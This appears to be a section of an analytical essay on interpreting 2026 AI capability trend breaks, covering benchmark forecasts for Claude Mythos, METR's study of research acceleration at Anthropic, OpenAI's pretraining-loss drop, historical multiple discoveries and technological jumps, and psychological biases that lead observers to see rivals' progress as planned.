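Outsiders converted Anthropic's figure for Mythos to Epoch's scale and got about 161. The line Epoch later fitted was at about 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with an upper edge of 164. A line fitted only to the nine records up to December 2025 is a harder test. It forecasts 158.4, with an upper edge of 161.2, so Mythos is barely inside. The converted score was also probably a little too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as abstatisticalconsulting explains in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal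 ECI*.

Both assessments use Anthropic's test results, but they seem to conflict because Anthropic compared Mythos with its own earlier models, while the outsiders compared it with the industry's frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0, about 2.2 points below the frontier line. If Mythos scored 161, Anthropic gained 6 points in two months. About 2.4 of those points match the frontier's normal progress over that time, and another 2.2 closed the earlier gap. That leaves Mythos about 1.4 points ahead of the frontier line, or little more than a month of progress.

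Time horizons were less help because METR's tests couldn't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted 16 hours from the relation between capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. Abstatisticalconsulting predicted 40.3 hours from Anthropic's index, and Forecasting AI Futures predicted 87 hours. In May METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, which was compatible with all three forecasts.

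#### A clearer jump in hacking

Anthropic claimed a leap in Mythos's ability to find weaknesses in software and to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test the second skill, into one index. On this index, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

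This result is much harder to dismiss as noise, because even the bottom of the interval is three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute also reports a large improvement, although it notes that models were already improving quickly in this field. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, they were partly relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos, or on benchmarks that both models had nearly mastered.

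Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding weaknesses. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may have found more because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

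The number of vulnerabilities a model finds depends on effort as well as ability. To separate them, an evaluator would need to give an older model the same budget on the same software.

#### Todd's explanations and his checks

Todd considered four explanations for the jump in Anthropic's benchmark scores. They lead to different expectations about later models.

If Mythos was a fluke, or if Anthropic was just catching up, later models should follow the industry's usual trend. Anthropic might instead have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times larger. A single increase like that would make future progress arrive earlier without permanently steepening the trend.

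The other two explanations imply continuing acceleration. Models might have learned general skills for planning and correcting mistakes, so they could soon manage much longer tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was now progressing three times as fast. Todd doubted the last explanation. He thought a more realistic productivity increase, about 1.6 times, would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute.

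He found the first two explanations the most plausible but ruled none out. He then named five things to watch over the next three months:

- whether Mythos reached about 6 hours on METR's 80% time horizon
- whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate
- whether better estimates appeared of how much AI was helping researchers
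- whether the price of compute kept rising

Naming the checks in advance made it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The benchmark checks are the most direct test of a trend break, because revenue and compute prices can change for many other reasons.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives METR's result for the 80% horizon as about 4 hours. That is less than 6 hours, but well above the 1 hour Todd gave for Opus 4.6. METR tested the early version of Mythos, so the April version might have done better. The result supports a real jump in coding ability, though a somewhat smaller one than Anthropic's index had implied.

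The next big releases gave little evidence that the trend had steepened. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's fitted line and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above it, both well within the 90% interval. No model on Epoch's list beat Fable 5 before mid-August, by which time the line had risen to 164.5, two points above Fable 5's score. If the industry's pace had doubled in April, the best score should have been moving further above the line.

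Epoch's list omits some restricted models, including an internal one that Anthropic described in August. Anthropic said this model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but that the gain was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index, the new model was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress, though thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects that this understates its usefulness for research.

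With Mythos, Anthropic therefore seems to have caught up and moved slightly ahead, with a much sharper advance in writing exploits. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the model was not a trend break, given its larger size and the time since the previous model. But he thinks developers' renewed ability to build larger models was itself effectively a break. These releases can't rule out a lasting acceleration inside Anthropic, and METR later found one when it had access to unreleased models.

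### A confirmed break and the developer's intent

A confirmed trend break isn't by itself evidence of intent. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a rival's programme is hostile at 1 to 9. If a break is equally likely whether the programme is hostile or commercial, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds should still be 1 to 9 after she confirms the break. More scores would make her surer that the break is real but wouldn't change those odds.

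## What causes a real break: planning, chance or shared conditions

A developer may have planned a trend break, found it by chance, or been the first to exploit conditions the whole field shared, such as cheaper chips and published methods. An observer who has confirmed a break needs to know the cause, because other laboratories can soon match a gain that came from shared conditions but may need years to match one that came from chance.

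### Whether discoveries are inevitable

Sociologists have argued about this since the 1920s. The case for shared conditions rests on discoveries that several people made independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), listed 148 of them, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that people's inborn ability hardly changes over a few centuries, so if inventions come faster in one period than another, the cause must be the stock of existing knowledge and the demand for new things. They argued, for example, that once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was bound to combine them.

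Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). With Elinor Barber, he had studied 264 "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. He argued that most discoveries with only one discoverer would have become multiples too if other scientists had not dropped their work after reading the first announcement. In about 400 of Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses, Merton found that Kelvin mentioned at least 32 of his own findings that others had also made. On this view, a great scientist mainly makes discoveries happen sooner, doing alone what several lesser scientists would have done between them.

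The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Multiple Discovery and Invention* (1979), showed that multiples can arise even if no discovery is inevitable. Suppose 100 researchers look for something and each has a 1% chance of finding it. On average one of them will succeed, but 37% of the time nobody does, 37% of the time exactly one does, and 26% of the time two or more do. When many people each have a small chance, the number of discoverers *k* follows the Poisson distribution, where *μ* is the average number:

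P(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*ᵏ / *k*!

Derek de Solla Price had already compared this distribution with Merton's list. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, so that *μ* is 1:

| Discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
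| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The fit is good for small groups and poor for the largest ones. If the model is roughly right, more than a third of possible discoveries went unmade in their time, and nobody could list them. If discoveries had been close to inevitable, *μ* would have been much higher. With an average of five discoverers, fewer than 1% of discoveries would go unmade, and groups of five would be twice as common as pairs, but in Merton's list pairs outnumber groups of five by 30 to 1.

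But Merton replied that the Poisson model assumes people keep searching after the first success, when publication usually stops them. A list of multiples therefore leaves out many people who were close behind. It may also include false multiples. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that inventors often built quite different machines that later went by the same name. Counting multiples can't settle the argument, but it shows that two people making the same discovery is weak evidence that it was inevitable.

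The case for chance is stronger when a discovery was possible for years and nobody made it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought it had made heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken apart instead, but hardly anyone followed this up. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for nuclear fission only in December 1938. Jakub Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, says that in deep learning, too, researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years.

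A lucky discovery can also create the shared conditions for the next one. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller in Zurich found that a copper oxide became a superconductor, carrying current without resistance, at a record high temperature. French chemists had already made the compound but had not tested it for superconductivity, and the discovery could easily have come years earlier or later. Once the news spread, many laboratories tried related materials, which made a further advance hard to avoid. Within months, teams in the United States and China had each reported a material that worked at more than twice the temperature.

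### Large jumps in earlier technologies

Many discoveries barely affect a trend. The research group AI Impacts studied the history of nearly forty measures, such as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the explosive power of bombs, to find out how often technology leaps. Katja Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress. If a record had risen by one unit a year and then rose by 120 in one step, the jump was worth 120 years.

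AI Impacts found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten were:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
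- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor that followed Bednorz and Müller's discovery

These figures don't show how likely any given technology is to leap, because the researchers looked partly for measures on which they suspected a jump. The list is more useful as evidence about causes. Nine of the ten were projects that somebody had set out to complete, and only the superconductor came from a search whose result nobody could have specified. Only three of the ten were weapons, so even if a huge jump suggests planning, it is weak evidence of hostility.

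By this standard the AI jumps of 2026 were small. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, the clearest jump of the spring. Even OpenAI's sudden fall in pretraining loss, which involved several models, equaled only about five years of progress at the earlier pace. A rival may still find five years alarming, but planners in other fields have achieved far larger breaks without any hidden brilliant insight.

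### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own the same day. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the better-known determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Computers can work out the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody had found a fast method for the permanent. The proofs show that no fast method exists using only addition and multiplication. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

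The coincidence of dates favours shared conditions. Suppose two companies work on a problem for four years, and each is equally likely to solve it in any month. The chance that their solutions arrive within a month of each other is about 4%. If the problem instead became solvable only with models from the last six months, the chance is about 31%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of shared conditions. The evidence is weaker than this ratio suggests, because a company with a finished proof has an obvious reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so the releases were probably closer together than the discoveries. Copying would also bring the dates together.

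Simonton's model needs some adjustment for cases like this. Human researchers differ in training and habits, so one person's failure is weak evidence about the next person's chances, but ten thousand copies of one AI model will often fail in the same way. Different companies' models also train on much of the same text, and the companies choose the same famous problems to prove their strength. When a new generation of models becomes good enough, the chance of success may therefore rise for every company at once.

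When attempts become easier, more of them are made, which also raises the average number of discoverers, *μ*. If 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success become 500, *μ* goes from 1 to 5, and the chance that everyone misses the discovery falls from 37% to less than 1%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, so it exaggerates the effect for copies of one model. Still, Ogburn and Thomas's argument may fit AI better than it fit people on well-known problems with answers that a computer can check.

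### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Two months earlier, a similar near-coincidence had led to an accusation. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

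The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November he and Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

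Some cases fall between independent discovery and copying. A team might hear only that a serious mathematician thinks an approach will work. It would have stolen nothing, but it would have learned where to look, which can be the hardest part. The two sides' public statements don't rule this out. Buckmaster and Alpöge's later proof makes it more plausible that they had a promising programme in September, but they would have been about as likely to find the proof whether or not OpenAI had heard of that programme.

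The speed of the search makes such disputes harder to settle. When copying a result took months, near-simultaneous publication was some evidence of independence. OpenAI's agents did about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single agent, in less than four days. A company with that capacity could hear a rumour and have a proof within days, so a short gap between announcements no longer helps show whether the results were independent.

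Older disputes suggest that dated private records might help. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of taking calculus from him, and Leibniz had seen some of Newton's papers on a visit to London in 1676. Historians cleared him largely because his dated notes show that he had the main ideas in 1675. The private records are less clear for Bell and Gray, and people still disagree about whether Bell borrowed from Gray's filing.

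### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI developers have notebooks of this sort too, in the form of training logs, compute budgets and scores for unreleased models. Outsiders have had one good look at them, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an evaluator, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether progress there had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

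METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's compute use, the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic turned down a few data requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

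METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of calculating the increase gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's early models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

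The shape of the change is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A jump alone can't explain the scores, but if this reading is right, less of the year's progress came from a lasting acceleration.

#### How METR arrived at a cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in Anthropic's training compute could still have driven much of the progress, but if that growth was no faster than before, it can't explain why progress sped up.

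With compute ruled out, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI's help with research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. In the spring, Todd had doubted that AI assistance was behind the jump at Mythos. METR's estimate doesn't quite contradict him, because METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew over time.

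The 80% is the weakest number in the study. Ruling out compute still leaves better data, new staff, ordinary good ideas and older projects that happened to succeed that year as possible causes. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If the estimate were accurate, it would also be hard to explain why the company had only doubled its pace, unless something other than researchers' time was holding it back.

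The comparison has other limits. The index measures tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved most. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index had at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

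#### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and used that right heavily. The public version lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that saying exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

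That is a reasonable worry, but it leaves rivals without the evidence they would need to judge the cause. They know METR's conclusion, and they know that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, chose which evidence they could see. Anthropic had reason to look fast to investors and careful to regulators, so it isn't obvious which way its choices would bias the evidence. METR was at least free to state its main conclusions and say where they relied on hidden evidence.

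Anthropic itself had struggled to say how fast it was moving. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

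### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's models show a sharper break on a different measure, pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the losses that OpenAI had published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The researchers would have expected a slowdown under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add compute and data.

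OpenAI says AI caused little of the steep part, which it credits mostly to long-term research and compute, but adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. Anthropic, which is in the same city, sped up within months of OpenAI, but METR thinks AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user outside OpenAI adds to the company's account, arguing that it had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept developing improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In this account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply those improvements and use chips it already had. Outsiders think a large training run takes three or four months, so the five or six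 months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for another one. The writer calls this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

A rough calculation shows why the idea is attractive. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the model that solved open mathematical problems in 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.76, or about 0.06 a year. If research had advanced steadily at that rate but its results had reached the models late, the chart would still show a long flat stretch and then a steep fall. The break would be real for anyone facing the new models, even though the research had not sped up.

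If a backlog caused the break, the loss should start to fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored ideas and spare chips. If AI is doing more of the research, the fast pace should continue or increase. A few more models should begin to show which explanation is right, if OpenAI keeps publishing their losses.

OpenAI's figures on its own staff are consistent with automation having played a modest role so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October, its agents' completion rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The agents are therefore useful, mostly in supporting work. But these figures don't measure how much faster the models improved as a result, because the tasks that haven't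 been automated can still hold up research.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new flagship model. The report, for which it consulted 12 senior leaders and specialists, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. AI wrote more than three quarters of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input, and people chose the research directions and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

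The figures behind this conclusion do suggest some acceleration. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the laboratory tracks Gemini with an index of 92 tests. The index had been rising by 0.091 points a month, but since 1 April 2026 it had risen by 0.118 points a month. That is a 30% increase in the rate, but over so few months it could be noise. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

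A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. METR would not be surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 times at Anthropic, which is close to the 1.4 times it got when it included all developers' models. The difference between a company with "no significant speed-up" and one that is "twice as fast" may therefore be smaller than those descriptions suggest.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) describes him as saying that it was driving the recent leap. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said something similar the same week as the October report.

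Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about newer models. AI, like compute, can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The two accounts were also given in different settings. A laboratory that reports rapid self-improvement in a safety document invites closer scrutiny, while a new chief whose company expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 will want to sound as if he is winning. A foreign analyst would conclude from the October report alone that money and chips had lifted Gemini, but from the interview alone that AI was already improving itself.

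### Compute, data and algorithms

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and public estimates had usually been too high. An outsider who inferred the size of a training run from a model's ability would therefore have assumed that Anthropic had concentrated more resources than it needed. Kaplan still called compute, which researchers also use for experiments, perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

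Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared losses with scores on the company's version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives some of the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning after pretraining raised the score by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored below both reasoning models. OpenAI's loss curve therefore stayed flat during one of the largest real accelerations on record, and the steep part in 2026 may have a different cause from earlier progress.

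"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the balance may differ for large models. Everything they tested was public, so any developer could have had those gains, which is how shared conditions advance a whole field.

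Algorithms and automation are also compatible explanations, because a better training method is an algorithmic gain whether a person or an AI thought of it. Kaplan describes what improved, while METR's 80% is an estimate of who or what made the improvement, so both can be right.

### Planned, and still a surprise

OpenAI planned its 2026 break in any ordinary sense, since it had paid for years of research and bought the computers to use it. But its leaders couldn't predict which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki recalls that it felt "deeply surreal" to read one result after another when the new model began settling questions that OpenAI's mathematicians had long thought about.

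Anthropic similarly foresaw the direction but, in METR's view, underestimated the speed-up in its August report. McCandlish says the company began arranging METR's study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

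Planners in other fields have misjudged their own work by as much. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. A foreign observer could have correctly concluded that the Americans meant to build a very large bomb, but would have been wrong to conclude that they meant it to yield 15 megatons. Observers of AI can easily make the same mistake, because the size of a jump is weak evidence of the size its makers were aiming for.

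The question of how much each cause contributed to a break can also have more than one right answer. Suppose a laboratory's pace would be 1.2 times the old one with AI assistance alone, 1.2 times with extra computers for experiments alone, and 1.9 times with both. Removing either the AI or the computers would then lower the pace by 0.7 times the old one, which is 78% of the gain. One director could honestly say that AI caused most of the acceleration, and another could say the same of the computers.

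Better access doesn't guarantee agreement. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, members of METR's team still disagreed about how much progress had accelerated, and their view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more detailed information. They and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Foreign ministry analysts who have only the released models and a few interviews should be even less certain. If they report with 95% confidence that one particular decision caused a rival's leap, their superiors should ask what evidence they have that people with access to the training logs lack.

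## Why observers tend to see a plan

An analyst who can't read a rival's training logs has to rely partly on assumptions about how rivals behave, and those assumptions often favour a planned push. Centralization bias is the tendency to see another actor's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. If a plan, an accumulated trend and a chance discovery would explain a jump equally well, an observer with this bias will choose the plan.

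### Jervis's hypotheses

Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) sets out fourteen hypotheses about how governments misjudge each other. The ninth is that governments see each other as more "centralized, disciplined, and coordinated" than they are.

His main explanation is that outsiders see only the finished policy. It may have come from a bargain between departments, a misunderstanding, or an official who ignored his instructions. Outsiders who don't know this invent a rational purpose for the policy, even though they know that such a purpose wouldn't explain their own government's decisions. People also dislike leaving incidents unexplained, so they fit accidents into the pattern they already see.

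Jervis noted that the same thing happens outside diplomacy. In labour disputes, each side may wrongly believe that the other takes its orders from a distant headquarters. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tend to see the other party as more disciplined and united, and they can't both be right.

Outsiders may also hear from only one part of a divided organisation. Jervis's tenth hypothesis is that governments mistake the views of another country's foreign ministry for those of its whole government, because they get most of their information from the ministry. An outsider who heard only one of Google DeepMind's two accounts of its recent progress could have made a similar mistake.

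Jervis's eighth hypothesis concerns hostility. He thought that statesmen had wrongly suspected major hostile plans more often than real aggressors had lulled them into a false sense of security. Some officials consider it their job to suspect every other state, and many feel that assuming the worst is safer. Jervis's eleventh hypothesis is that when another state's action hurts them, statesmen tend to assume the harm was intended. An observer can therefore infer a plan from the harm, without any evidence about the rival's decisions.

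Jervis illustrated these hypotheses with historical cases but did not count how often each error occurs, so his claim that governments are too suspicious more often than too trusting is an informed impression. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) explains why counting is difficult. Scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately friendly states judge each other. A state's intentions may also remain uncertain even after historians have read all its records.

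### Why a plan makes a better story

Intelligence analysts learn to look for such mistakes, but they make them too. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), which draws on experiments in cognitive psychology, compares analysts with historians in chapter 11. A scientist can often test an explanation on many similar cases, but an analyst usually has only one case and a few fragments of evidence to fit into a story. Analysts tend to accept the most coherent story, and a plan makes a more coherent story than a series of accidents.

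People also prefer almost any cause to chance. During the Second World War, Londoners thought they saw patterns in where German bombs fell, and some used them to decide where to live, but the hits were close to random. The Germans presumably did have targets, but these changed and the bombs often missed, so Londoners could learn very little about the plan from where the bombs fell. Psychologists made a similar mistake with their own experiments. They rarely attributed a surprising result to chance variation in the sample, because they could always think of a more persuasive cause.

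Heuer's analysts knew that governments blunder, bargain and misunderstand orders, but they could seldom document this at the time because the evidence comes out years later, in memoirs and archives. Evidence of planning, such as speeches, strategies and budgets, is often public from the start. Even an unbiased analyst would therefore see more evidence of planning than of accident, and would need to allow for the difference.

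Heuer also describes a bias toward believing that causes resemble their effects, so that a large effect must have a large cause. He thought this helped explain the appeal of conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination, since many people could not accept that one insignificant man had changed history. An AI observer who assumes this will look for a huge programme behind every huge gain. But work begun by two researchers in Zurich led to the superconductor that put its field more than a century ahead of trend.

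A few memorable cases can make the link between plans and jumps look stronger than it is. Heuer describes an experiment in which nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to an illness. In one version the two were unrelated, but 25 cards showed both, and 18 of the 19 nurses saw at least a weak relationship. None of the 86 participants across the various versions understood that they needed to compare all four combinations of symptom and illness.

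Suppose an observer looks at 100 AI models in the same way:

| | Beat the forecast | Did not beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Government had announced an AI plan | 25 | 25 |
| Government had announced no plan | 25 | 25 |

An observer will probably remember the 25 models in the top left cell, because they beat the forecast after a government promised progress. But half the models beat the forecast both with a plan and without one, so these figures give no reason to think the plans helped.

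### Character and circumstances

Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. It distinguishes internal causes, such as character and beliefs, from external ones, such as incentives and pressure. People tend to give too much weight to character when they explain what others do. They more readily explain their own behaviour by their circumstances, partly because they know those circumstances better.

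Heuer gives the peace negotiations between Egypt and Israel in 1978 and 1979 as an example. According to an observer he quotes, Egyptians said they were willing to sign because they wanted peace, and that Israel was compromising under American pressure. Israelis said they had always wanted peace, and that Egypt was giving way because of its weak economy and Israel's military strength. Each side attributed its own good behaviour to its character and the other's to circumstances, but blamed the other's bad behaviour on the other's character.

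Later research suggests the contrast is less general than Heuer thought. In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 published studies and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own behaviour and other people's. But the difference did appear for negative events, and a rival's sudden advance is a negative event for the people it worries.

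Specialists' knowledge of the pressures on a country's leaders should help them interpret its actions, but they can also adopt those leaders' point of view. During the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought China was being provocative, while its China specialists blamed Soviet arrogance.

### Experiments on intention

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, tested whether people see intention by default. In the first of three studies, participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which describe actions that can be deliberate or accidental, and chose the better interpretation. The half who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions to be intentional.

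In the second study, which didn't mention accidents, people described the actions in their own words. They gave more intentional interpretations, even of "She broke the vase". In the third, some participants judged 12 sentences as intentional or unintentional, and others judged them as pleasant or unpleasant. Those who had judged intention remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset took this as a sign that seeing an action as an accident requires extra thought.

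Other researchers have had mixed results. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that time pressure made no difference, and that people were faster and more consistent when they judged an action to be unintentional. In *Syntax and intentionality*, Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014) found that people under time pressure were more likely to think that the subject of a sentence had acted intentionally, but less likely to think so of the object. A headline such as "China leaps ahead in AI" makes the country the subject, so it may encourage hurried readers to think the country intended the leap.

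These experiments are only indirect evidence of centralization bias. Participants judged whether one person had meant to do one thing, whereas observers of an AI jump must judge whether thousands of people in different organisations were following a common plan. Observers also usually have more than a few seconds to decide.

### Imagining the rival's point of view

A natural remedy is to ask observers to imagine the situation as the rival sees it. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* with a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma, especially among the Chinese participants.

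Taking the other side's perspective often made people favour escalation instead of cooperation, but the effect depended on what they already believed. An American who imagines herself in the Chinese government's position may conclude that China is frightened and would welcome restraint. But if she already thinks China is ambitious, she may imagine its government studying her own country's weaknesses, and want more weapons.

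Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese judge each other, also warns that perspective-taking can amplify conflict. But *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports that people with more empathy for other countries were more willing to support international agreements, although party loyalty weakened the effect. Empathy may work better when people are considering a treaty that binds both sides than when they are deciding whether to arm against a rival.

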